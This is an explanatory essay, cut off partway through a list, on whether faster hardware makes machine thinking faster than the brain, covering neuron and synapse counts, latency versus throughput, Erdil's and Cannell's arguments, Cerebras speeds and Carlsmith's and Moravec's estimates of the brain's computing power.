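# Hardware speed, network size and intelligence

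## The argument from faster components, and two objections to it

Brains and computer chips both work through very large numbers of small parts, but a chip's parts are much faster. A neuron, or nerve cell, takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, while a transistor, the electronic switch used in chips, can switch in less than a billionth of a second. Some writers infer from this gap that machines built of transistors will match the human mind, or will think much as people do but thousands of times faster. Others accept the gap but doubt the inference. Their two objections concern how a network's ability depends on its size and how anyone would learn the right way to connect its parts.

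### The parts and their numbers

When a neuron receives enough signals from its neighbours, it sends out a brief electrical pulse, called a spike. The spike affects other neurons through connections called synapses. Synapses vary in strength, so a single spike may affect some neurons strongly and others hardly at all.

An artificial neural network copies the outline of this arrangement in arithmetic. Its units pass numbers along connections. Each connection multiplies the number by a weight, and each unit adds up the numbers it receives and sends on a result. Training means adjusting the weights, also known as parameters, on data until the outputs are good, and inference means running the finished network. Nearly all such networks exist as software. The weights are stored in memory, and general-purpose circuits fetch them and do the multiplying, so a transistor is not the counterpart of an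 artificial neuron.

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer; the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) repeats both numbers. Goriely's *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) traced the total to a 2009 study of four men's brains, and calculated that four brains can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got data that imply 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. An error of this size matters little in comparisons between numbers that differ by powers of ten.

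Estimates of synapse counts are rougher. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) describes one method, which multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each, then halves the result because every synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. Modellers can also start from density, and *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre of cortex. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the whole brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, each carrying an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Fast neurons reach a hundred spikes per second or more, so a neuron's top rate is far above its typical rate.

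A good current example for the chip is Rubin, made by the American company NVIDIA. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*, reported in July that it was entering general availability. NVIDIA lists 336 billion transistors and up to 288 gigabytes of memory. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, give a clock rate of 2.38 gigahertz, meaning that its timing signal ticks 2.38 billion times per second. They put its output at 35 petaflops, or 35 thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second, on numbers stored in four bits each. NVIDIA advertises 50 petaflops, but the chip approaches that only when many of the numbers are zeros.

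| | Human brain | One Rubin chip |
|---|---|---|
| Switching parts | roughly 61 to 99 billion neurons | 336 billion transistors |
| Adjustable connections | 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses | at most 576 billion four-bit weights in memory |
| Rate | 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, about 100 in fast neurons | 2.38 billion clock ticks per second |

Although the chip has more transistors than the brain has neurons, the brain has at least 170 times more synapses than the weights the chip can store. NVIDIA sells Rubin in racks of 72. One rack could hold about 41 trillion four-bit weights if it held nothing else, so it would take between two and three racks to match the lower synapse count and about 24 to match the higher one. This assumes that one four-bit number can perform the function of one synapse, which nobody has established.

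### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in numbered premises, the argument runs:

1. Electronic components are much faster than neurons.
2. Engineers can assemble enough of them into one machine.
3. So the machine's raw capacity, the elementary work it can do per second, equals or exceeds the brain's.
4. So the machine's cognitive ability equals or exceeds the brain's.

The argument involves two kinds of speed. Latency is the time one step takes before the next step that depends on it can start, and throughput is the total work done per second, including work done in parallel. Premise 1 is about latency, while premise 3 is about throughput and follows from the first two premises by multiplying the number of parts by the rate of each. Premise 4 needs a further assumption, usually unstated, that ability increases with capacity.

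In the early 1980s, premise 2 was the contested one. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, the computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that Gene Amdahl, the leading computer architect of the day, had offered a sort of mathematical proof that parallel machines grow less efficient with every processor added. Engineers had joined six processors and had not got six times the speed. Hillis disbelieved the proof because people recognise faces quickly even though neurons are very slow, so many slow parts working at once must be able to do it.

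Hillis went on to build such a machine, with 65,536 processors in a five-foot cube. Most of the engineering went into the switching system that let the processors exchange messages. He later wrote in a 1992 essay, *What Is Massively Parallel Computing, and Why Is It Important?*, that there was "no obvious upper limit" to the power engineers could reach by adding processors, and that communication between them was the hardest part.

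### Ten thousand times faster

The best-known recent version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In its first chapter they observe that transistors switch billions of times per second, while even an unusually fast neuron spikes only about a hundred times. Then they make an allowance. Suppose that doing the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations. At one gigahertz:

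- 1,000,000,000 operations per second ÷ 1,000 operations per spike = 1,000,000 spikes' worth of work per second
- 1,000,000 ÷ 100 spikes per second = 10,000

They therefore conclude that a machine could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a human. The same calculation with Rubin's clock rate gives a factor of 23,800.

The thousand operations run in sequence, but each can use any number of transistors in parallel. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they allow a thousand in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement. They begin with a deliberately naive model of the brain in which every neuron is either firing or silent. A large bank of transistors stores the pattern of firing, and fixed circuitry computes the next pattern. Such a device would run at transistor speed, but they grant that it is probably too crude, since real spikes rise and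 fall at different rates, and that it could not learn, since its rules are fixed. So they suppose that capturing a spike's effect takes a thousand readings, each depending on the one before. This covers only what a spike transmits. They know of no agreed figure for how many operations a neuron needs to "decide" whether to fire, though they would be surprised if the shortest possible sequence were well over a thousand operations long.

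A device of this kind would be big. One transistor for each of 100 trillion synapses would use up about 300 Rubin chips, not counting the circuitry needed to make use of them. Real AI chips need less hardware because many weights share each multiplying unit. From the figures that Chu and colleagues give, Rubin has about 7.3 million four-bit multiplying units, so if its memory were full of weights, each unit would have to process nearly 80,000 of them in turn. That sharing is one reason not to infer a speed of thought from a clock rate, an inference the researcher Ege Erdil also rejects in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*.

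Yudkowsky and Soares offer the number as a bound on what is physically possible. They assume a machine that already thinks like a human and calculate only how fast it could do so. They place the advantage at some point after people discover how to make computers do "the right sort of computations at all". That is a large condition, and the calculation doesn't help show that it can be met. Read this way, the passage strongly supports premise 1 but assumes the hard part of premise 4.

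### Hillis's sum

Forty years earlier Hillis had done a similar calculation and drawn a different lesson. Hillis (1985), in *The Connection Machine*, the MIT doctoral thesis behind his parallel computer, starts from a painting by Picasso. Anyone can glance at it and say that it shows a group of people and horses. The fastest computers of 1985, Hillis judged, would have needed many days. Slow parts could not be the reason, because a transistor switched about a million times faster than a neuron. Nor could a shortage of parts:

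- brain: 10¹⁰ neurons × 10³ switchings per second = 10¹³ per second
- computer: 10⁹ transistors × 10⁹ switchings per second = 10¹⁸ per second

The thesis mistakenly gives the computer's lead as 10,000 times, when its own figures work out to 100,000. Either way, the computer should have won easily, and Hillis asked, "Where did the calculation go wrong?"

Hillis's answer was partly that most of a computer's hardware sat idle. Early designers had built processors from fast, expensive vacuum tubes and memories from slower, cheaper components, and had kept the two separate so that the tubes stayed busy. By 1985 both were made of silicon, but they were still separate. Two or three per cent of the silicon did the processing while the rest mostly waited, and the actual number of switching events was less than a tenth of one per cent of the theoretical number. Building bigger machines made the problem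 worse, because memory was easier to enlarge than processors. Hillis proposed distributing the memory among about a million tiny processors.

Idleness may not account for the whole failure. A tenth of one per cent of 10¹⁸ is 10¹⁵, which is still a hundred times Hillis's figure for the brain. He gave only an upper limit, so the true share could have been lower, but it would have had to be a thousandth of one per cent to match the brain. Knowledge was probably missing too. Hillis wrote that nobody fully understood "the algorithms of thinking" or knew in general how to fit raw power to a task. In each of his examples, the gain depends on connecting the processors in the pattern of the problem. The pattern is a flat grid for an image, the circuit's own layout for a circuit simulation, and a web of concepts for common-sense knowledge, in which "apple" has a link to "red".

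His result also depended heavily on what he chose to count. If synapses are the brain's components and each switches a thousand times per second, as he assumed, the brain's total rises to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸, which wipes out most or all of the computer's lead. With Carlsmith's average spike rates, it drops back to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵. (Estimates of the brain's computing power in FLOP/s, arithmetic operations per second, vary about as widely, for related reasons.) A 1999 lecture slide from the University of Washington did count synapses. It compared 10¹⁵ synapses with 10⁹ transistors on a chip, a millionfold lead for biology, and a biological time resolution of 100 millionths of a second with a clock tick of 100 trillionths, a millionfold lead for silicon. The slide included the questions "An even match??? Or the wrong comparison???"

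The same calculation with Rubin no longer gives a tie. Biology has about 3,000 times as many components, but silicon's are about 240,000 times faster, so silicon comes out about 80 times ahead. The slide's other question remains, because a synapse and a transistor do such different jobs that a ratio between their totals has no obvious meaning.

### Size and wiring

The size objection is that ability need not grow in proportion to the number of parts. If ability grows slowly at first and faster later, a network with a tenth of the connections may have much less than a tenth of the ability, and running it ten times as fast may not make up for the loss.

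Hillis comes close to saying this in another of his Web of Stories interviews. He says researchers had sound ideas about training networks, but a network needed "very, very large numbers" of neurons before interesting behaviour emerged. His machine let him simulate perhaps 10,000 times as many neurons as before, which was still too few by a factor of a thousand or a million. He is more guarded in an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2024), where he says that early networks worked poorly because of their scale, "or I believed it was the scale". These are memories, and the later success of bigger networks may have influenced them. They also address only half of the objection. Hillis says that slow computers kept networks too small, but not whether a small network could have caught up by running faster.

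*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* presents a weaker claim as a counterargument that needs answering. The claim is that scaled-up AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with roughly the range of a human mind) will always be smarter than less scaled-up ones. It doesn't specify how much smarter, and the dispute over speed depends on the size of that difference.

The objection disputes the step from premise 3 to premise 4, not premise 1. Throughput is the number of parts multiplied by their speed, so a few fast parts can match many slow ones. If ability depends separately on the number of parts, equal throughput does not bring equal ability. Premise 2 also becomes more expensive to satisfy, because "enough" components must then mean something like the brain's own number of connections, however fast the components are. Builders with enough money can meet that requirement.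 The objection largely does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, since the machine they imagine includes all of the brain's neurons.

Adding hardware does not answer the wiring objection. Wiring means which components connect to which, and how strongly. In an artificial network, it is the architecture, or layout, and the weights. A warehouse of parts equal to the brain's in number, speed and memory has no cognitive ability until someone or something determines the wiring. Premises 1 to 3 can all be true of that warehouse, but premise 4 is false of it. In 1985 Hillis described the difficulty as "how to program the hardware to the job". The usual modern reply is that training finds the weights, so nobody has to know them beforehand. The strength of that reply depends on what training requires.

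### Three tenfold comparisons

Testing the size objection requires specifying what stays fixed when a network shrinks. The reference network here has 500 billion weights, runs 20 steps per second and uses every weight once per step.

| Comparison | The two networks | Weights used per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times smaller at the same speed | 50 billion weights at 20 steps per second, against 500 billion at 20 | 1 trillion against 10 trillion |
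| Ten times smaller and ten times faster (the equal-throughput comparison) | 50 billion at 200, against 500 billion at 20 | 10 trillion each |
| Ten times faster against ten times larger | 500 billion at 200, against 5 trillion at 20 | 100 trillion each |

Shrinking a network at constant speed isolates the effect of size, but it doesn't speed up the small network to compensate. The equal-throughput comparison does, so it is the fair test of whether speed can substitute for size. Both networks perform the same number of operations per second, but at four bits per weight the small one takes up 25 gigabytes of memory and the large one 250.

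A network that takes the same steps in a tenth of the time gives the same answer sooner. Speed can make up for smaller size only if the network uses the saved time to take more steps and those steps improve the answer.

Someone upgrading an existing network might have to choose between making it ten times faster and making it ten times larger. The two options differ in speed and size by the same ratios as the networks in the equal-throughput comparison, but the better choice may differ because each network is ten times bigger than its counterpart there. Suppose that some ability appears only above 100 billion weights. Cutting the reference network to 50 billion weights would then destroy that ability, and perhaps no amount of extra speed would restore it. Enlarging the network to 5 trillion weights, however, might add little, so the extra speed could be the better upgrade.

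## Why a chip's clock rate is not its speed of thought

A clock tick is far shorter than any useful piece of thinking. A single multiplication takes a chip several ticks, an AI model needs a long chain of multiplications for each word it writes, and a hard question may need thousands of words of reasoning. So a chip's clock rate is a poor guide to how soon an answer will arrive.

### One model, four speeds

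Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026, is a language model, a network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, ranks it first of 74 models for intelligence and 72nd of 73 for time per task. Its speed depends on the measure. The table uses the firm's figures for latency and task time. The assumption that the model runs on Rubin chips and serves 100 people at once is for illustration.

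| Measure | Speed |
|---|---|
| Clock rate | 2.38 billion ticks per second |
| Latency | about 10 milliseconds per token, or 103 tokens per second |
| Throughput | 10,300 tokens per second across all 100 users |
| Time to finish a task | 44.1 minutes |

On these figures, the chip runs through 23 million clock cycles for every token. Serving more people raises throughput but doesn't make anyone's answer arrive sooner.

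Fable generates tokens fairly quickly. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* listed an average of 81 tokens per second for models comparable to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yet Fable takes more than three times the median of 12.9 minutes to finish a task, mostly because it writes so much. It produced 275 million tokens over the firm's full set of tests, compared with a median of 72.8 million. The first token of an answer appears after 231.55 seconds, long enough to generate nearly 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

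### Erdil's calculation

In January 2024 Ege Erdil worked out why a language model needs so many clock ticks per token. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a large grid of weights (matrix multiplication) and passes the results up to the next layer, which cannot start until the one below it has finished.

Erdil's example in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* is NVIDIA's A100, a chip with a clock rate of 1.41 gigahertz. Reading from its nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With other overheads, the chip needs about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) to do any matrix multiplication at all, which is more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication big enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has around 100 layers, with at least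 two multiplications in sequence in each:

- 100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds per token
- 1 second ÷ 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens per second

The limit applies only to tokens that depend on one another. The chip can work on many other people's requests in the same 20 milliseconds. Erdil therefore thought that throughput was the better guide to cognitive capability, and that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people.

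Some readers replied that AI is far faster than humans at every task it can do. Erdil answered that "far faster" covers gaps of very different sizes. A model generating 50 tokens per second writes perhaps 20 words per second, about twenty times as fast as a quick typist. Computers multiply 32-bit whole numbers at least ten billion times as fast as humans. A model with fewer layers also produces text faster, but the text is worse. GPT-3.5 had lower latency than GPT-4, but few people would have called it the better thinker.

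Erdil used chess as a counterexample. In 1997, programs on ordinary computers could match the best humans only with vastly more time per move. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at about the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

The 100 microseconds per multiplication is a weak point in the calculation, because it reflects a choice to use the chip efficiently rather than a physical limit. At Erdil's own minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, and the ceiling rises to about 1,100 tokens per second. An A100 could not do a real model's large multiplications that fast, but a machine with more hardware per multiplication might.

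### Past fifty tokens per second

Such machines already exist. The company Cerebras makes each of its chips from an entire wafer, the silicon disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalls demonstrating a Cerebras system in October 2024, nine months after Erdil's post. It ran Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, at 2,000 tokens per second.

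That model was small compared with the leading ones, but larger models have since reached high speeds too. In May 2026 Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens per second. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), this was 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest provider and 23 times the median.

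Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, describes how Cerebras runs models of about 3 trillion weights at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second or more. Ordinary AI chips are held back mainly by having to fetch the weights repeatedly from outside the processor. A Cerebras wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory on the silicon. Chieng gives the example of Kimi K3, whose weights take up about 1,500 gigabytes at four bits each, or 16 gigabytes for each of its 93 layers. In 69 of the layers, the model keeps only a small summary of the text so far, so two of these layers fit on one wafer. The other 24 layers store details of every earlier token and get a wafer each, which brings the total to 59 wafers.

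The weights then stay in place, and only the intermediate results travel from wafer to wafer, at about 2 microseconds per hop. If every token needs one full pass through the network, a rate of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second allows 500 to 1,000 microseconds per pass, or 5 to 11 microseconds per layer, compared with the 200 Erdil had allowed. The 58 hops take 116 microseconds of each pass.

While a request passes through one wafer, the other 58 would be idle, so Cerebras fills them with other people's requests. Each wafer can also take a small group of requests at a time. Chieng explains that small groups reduce the latency of each request, while large ones raise total throughput. Customers pay for whichever of the two they want. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic sells a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the token speed at double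 the price.

Most customers get far lower speeds than Cerebras offers. VentureBeat's ratio implies a median of about 43 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, slightly below the limit of 50 that Erdil had calculated. Speed also depends on how a model is run. In October 2026 the price tracker ModelIndex listed one provider running Kimi K3 at 7 tokens per second and another at 150, both with four-bit weights, in *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Erdil's limit was a good estimate of the speed of ordinary service, but it was far too low for the fastest service customers could buy.

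Speed is not proportional to clock rate across machines as different as a chip and a brain, but a higher clock rate does make a machine faster when everything else stays the same. Cerebras's CS-4 system, introduced in August 2026, runs its wafers at about twice the previous clock rate without a new chip design. The increase came from a new way of delivering power, according to *Cerebras Systems présente son nouveau système de serveurs à l'échelle d'un rack* (2026). Cerebras says each wafer is up to twice as fast as before. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026), reports a speed of over 4,400 tokens per second on a model with 120 billion weights.

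### Steps in sequence and total work

The debate over clock rates resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published their factor of 10,000. In an online discussion of the passage, critics disputed its allowance of 1,000 transistor operations per spike. One critic considered a neuron that has 1,000 synapses and fires about once per second. At one arithmetic operation per synapse, each spike corresponds to 1,000 arithmetic operations, each of which takes a great many transistor switchings. The critic did not rule out a total of billions of switchings per spike.

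Defenders replied that the total doesn't matter if the chip can do the work in parallel. One estimated that a multiplication takes about eight clock ticks, so a chip with 1,000 multipliers could do the multiplications for all 1,000 synapses in eight ticks. Adding up the results takes longer, but the chip can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds. If an addition also takes eight ticks, the whole calculation takes 88 ticks, well within the book's allowance.

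The reply is right about time, but the approach would need an enormous amount of hardware. By the same defender's figures, a 16-bit multiplier takes about 20,000 transistors, so 1,000 of them take 20 million. Giving each of 86 billion neurons 1,000 multipliers would take as many transistors as there are in about 5 million Rubin chips, for the multipliers alone.

Another critic imagined 7,000 neurons, all connected to one another, and calculated that an NVIDIA H100 would need about a millisecond, or a million ticks, to work out the effect of one round of spikes. This estimate is far too high because it assumes 700 billion operations, the number needed to multiply two 7,000-by-7,000 matrices. A single pattern of firing is one column of 7,000 numbers, so working out its effect takes only 49 million multiplications. Even a full millisecond is a tenth of the time the critic allowed the neurons.

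The defenders' other argument was about heat. A circuit uses more power the faster it switches, so the heat a device gives off per unit of volume is a rough measure of how much switching its parts do. From this, one defender estimated silicon's lead over the brain at about 10,000 times, the same as the book's figure, and concluded that once engineers know how to run the brain's computations in silicon, they will be able to run them much faster. A similar calculation, made in reply to Erdil's post, gives 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre for a processor and 0.01 for the brain, a ratio of 100,000.

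This persuaded one commenter, who had earlier called it "utterly false" that AI thinking would speed up drastically. The commenter withdrew the objection and said the book's argument pointed in the right direction. The critic who had spoken of billions of operations disagreed with the withdrawal.

Power density is weaker evidence than that exchange suggests. It shows that silicon can tolerate a lot of switching, but not how much of that switching does useful work, and chips use much of their power just to move data. The argument about sequential steps is better. It establishes that the shortest possible time for a thought depends on the longest chain of dependent steps, and nobody in the discussion gave a good reason to think that a spike needs a chain of more than 1,000. The critics' totals determine how much hardware a builder would need to reach that shortest time. One critic roughly accepted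 this, agreeing that a large cluster might think far faster than any human but pointing out that one such machine would cost far more than one person.

### Why the brain is slow

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain evolved slow parts rather than fast ones because of energy constraints. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres per second. Both figures are about a million times lower than a chip's. Cannell estimates that a digital circuit at the brain's voltages could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons, so low voltage explains only part of the gap.

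Power use rises in proportion to switching rate, however. Cannell takes the brain to be close to the physical limit of energy efficiency already, at about 10 watts. A device with the same number of synapses would then use:

- 10 watts at a thousand cycles per second
- 10 kilowatts at a million
- 10 megawatts at a billion, with a surface hotter than the sun's if it were the size of a brain

An animal with 10 watts available can run either a huge, slow memory or a tiny, fast one. Cannell argues that the huge, slow memory is the more powerful design, partly because a creature that learns has to store what it has learned.

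The memory also has to be close to the computation. A synapse stores a connection's strength and applies it in the same place. An ordinary AI chip keeps its weights a few centimetres from where it uses them, and Cannell calculates that reading a brain's worth of weights across that distance once would take almost 3,000 joules. Doing so 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, and it has about 10,000 synapses for every neuron. Cerebras has moved partway towards this arrangement by leaving the weights in place and sending only the results.

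Cannell also points out that a 2021 graphics chip could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Connecting 1,000 chips to get that memory would also provide enough arithmetic to run 1,000 copies of the network. Such hardware can more easily run many minds at normal speed than one fast mind.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the brain is near the limit, which depends on rough estimates of what a synapse does and how precisely. Even if Cannell is right, the argument explains why an animal with a limited food supply has a slow brain, but doesn't rule out a fast machine whose owner can pay for megawatts of power.

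### Heat and distance

A fast machine of that kind has to get rid of its heat. The obvious way is to spread its parts out, but then signals have further to travel. A signal moving at half the speed of light covers about 15 centimetres in one tick of a one-gigahertz clock.

In reply to Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed an extreme design with a separate multiplier for every weight, instead of shared ones. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The engineer estimated that such hardware could run a brain-like network one or two million times faster than the brain. Erdil applied the design to a network with a quadrillion (10¹⁵) weights, about as many as the highest estimate of the brain's synapses. The silicon would cover about two square kilometres. Light can cross one kilometre only 300,000 times per second, so a clock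 that had to keep the whole machine in step could run at most 300 times faster than the brain, far below the engineer's estimate.

The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip with one clock. Thousands of chips, each with its own fast clock, would handle parts of a layer and pass results to their neighbours over optical links. Erdil replied that the delay per token would be about the same, since the signal still has to travel from one end to the other. That seems right, but 300,000 passes per second would still be 150 times faster than 2,000 tokens per second. Cerebras's hops are also not close to the speed-of-light limit, because light travels 600 metres in 2 microseconds.

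Heat is a more immediate constraint. A CS-4 rack holds three wafers and, according to 凤凰网, is rated at about 125 to 135 kilowatts. Kimi K3's 59 wafers would fill 20 racks and draw up to 2.7 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. The racks serve many people at once, so the power per conversation is much lower, but someone who wanted a single very fast mind would have to power all 20 racks.

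The engineer thought the million-fold machine was possible but would not be built, because slower, shared hardware earns more from the same silicon and electricity.

### Ways to cut latency

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by the essayist Gwern, considers how low latency could go if somebody paid for it. It starts with a demonstration in which a Cerebras system wrote a program in 1.5 seconds. Gwern lists ten ways to go faster, only one of which is raising the clock rate, with more aggressive cooling.

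Several of the other methods reduce the amount of text. Programmers could design a language in which a whole program takes only a few tokens. Developers could cut the model's reasoning down to the useful steps, or train the model to do most of it in a few passes without writing it out. Other methods shrink the network by storing weights in fewer bits, merging layers or dropping layers that take a lot of computation. The software could also stop computing once an answer is clear, run several short attempts in parallel, or prepare replies while the user is still deciding what to say.

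The remaining suggestions concern hardware. A manufacturer could make a chip only for language models, or build one model's weights permanently into the circuit. It could go further and retrain the model into an irregular network of logic gates without separate layers, so that signals take the shortest path. The last suggestion is to compute with light.

Gwern "wouldn't be surprised" if all of these methods together cut the 1,500 milliseconds to 10. This is a guess, and the 150-fold gain assumes that the ten methods don't interfere with one another. Some of them replace the model with a smaller one, which may be less capable. Gwern suggests running ten fast copies and choosing the best result, which works only to the extent that extra computation can make up for having fewer weights.

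### What speed buys

A lead in speed helps most where opponents react to each other. Gwern gives the example of financial trading, where a firm that is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by watching its opponent's fingers and choosing a moment later. In the video game StarCraft, the program AlphaStar could win by controlling its units faster than any human, even without a better plan. A crude controller that corrects itself every millisecond can also do things that are impossible for a cleverer but slower one.

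Cerebras advertises a similar advantage in repairing failed websites and fighting off cyberattacks. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes a service that runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, 11 times the speed of the earlier Claude Fable 5. In Cerebras's own test, however, the service completed an exam of 2,500 questions only seven times as fast as Fable 5, taking 11 hours and 11 minutes against 78 hours and 27 minutes. This comparison is loose because the models may have written different amounts. In a test on office work, the service finished 5.6 times as fast as the ordinary version of Sol.

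Gains shrink further when a task involves waiting for something other than the model. If waiting takes up a share *w* of the original time and the thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*) times faster. The same arithmetic is behind Amdahl's doubts about parallel computers, where the work that processors cannot share takes the place of waiting. If a tenth of a project is waiting, thinking 10,000 times faster speeds up the project by slightly less than 10 times. If a thousandth of it is waiting, the gain is about 900 times.

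The engineer who proposed the million-fold machine made the same concession about robots. Motors cannot move that fast, and a camera needs time to collect enough light for a picture. Research and development would reach its physical limits at much lower speeds. An eight-hour overnight experiment would seem to last nine years to a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one.

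## What it means for hardware to equal the brain

Hardware parity means that a machine equals the brain on a stated physical measure, such as arithmetic, memory, communication between parts or power. A machine can be far ahead of the brain on one measure and far behind on another. The brain's figures are uncertain because they have to be estimated. Published estimates of the arithmetic needed to match it range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second, with the highest for a simulation that tracks single molecules.

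### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed those estimates and made new ones for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asked how many arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can.

Saying that hardware has "enough" computing power to match the brain is a weaker claim than saying its power is "equivalent" to the brain's. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge by studying the only one in the area. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge, though a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, there is no clear answer to how many bricks it is "equivalent" to.

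| Method | What it starts from | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | signals between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | a program that does the work of one part of the brain, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ from the visual cortex, 10¹² to 10²⁰ from the retina |
| Limit | the brain's energy supply and the physics of erasing information | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | the rate at which messages pass between neurons | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

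Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. It assumes that a process inside a cell matters to a task only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can then leave out most of the chemistry. The inputs appear in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). Its lowest synapse count, its highest average firing rate and a middling 10 FLOP per spike give:

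- 10¹⁴ synapses × 1 spike per second = 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses per second
- 10¹⁴ arrivals × 10 FLOP each = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

If a spike reaching a synapse only adds the synapse's strength to a running total in the receiving neuron, one FLOP is enough each time. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. The lowest inputs (10¹⁴ synapses, 0.1 spikes per second, 1 FLOP) give 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the highest (10¹⁵ synapses, 1 spike per second, 100 FLOP) give 10¹⁷. Determining when each neuron fires also takes computation. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, this adds another 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that learning, and other signals such as chemicals that drift between cells, would not raise the total much, since most of them are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

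Many earlier writers multiplied the same quantities and differed mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they assumed. Their rough agreement is weak evidence because one mistake about what a spike does would make all of their estimates wrong.

The functional estimate from the visual cortex starts with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognise. In the middle case, Carlsmith assumes that fully matching human recognition would take 100 times as much computation, and that the brain devotes 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of its capacity to the task. These two assumptions, which Carlsmith calls "very made-up", give an estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

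The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. This is not a strict ceiling, since the brain may work in ways that don't resemble ordinary arithmetic.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Both judgements assume that someone already has the right software, "which may be very hard to create", and enough memory and bandwidth to keep the processors busy. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk may lean towards low estimates.

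Much of the disagreement among those experts concerned the burden of proof. Some started from simple models of neurons, which had worked fairly well, and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started from the cell's full complexity and wanted evidence that parts of it could safely be left out. Present-day neuroscience can't easily settle the disagreement. When Jonas and Kording applied its standard techniques to a simulated microprocessor, which they could observe completely, they found structure in the data but could not work out how the chip processed information.

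### Moravec's retina

The best-known functional estimate is by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who began comparing computers to eyes in the 1970s. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) calculated that human vision applies about 10,000 simple operations per second to images of a million points. A PDP-10, a research computer of the time, would have taken 160 seconds to apply one operation to one image, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec blamed a gap of about this size for the disappointing progress of AI.

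Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, has a simpler calculation. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times per second. Robot vision programs need about 100 computer instructions for each detection:

- 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second
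- 10⁹ × 100,000, because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

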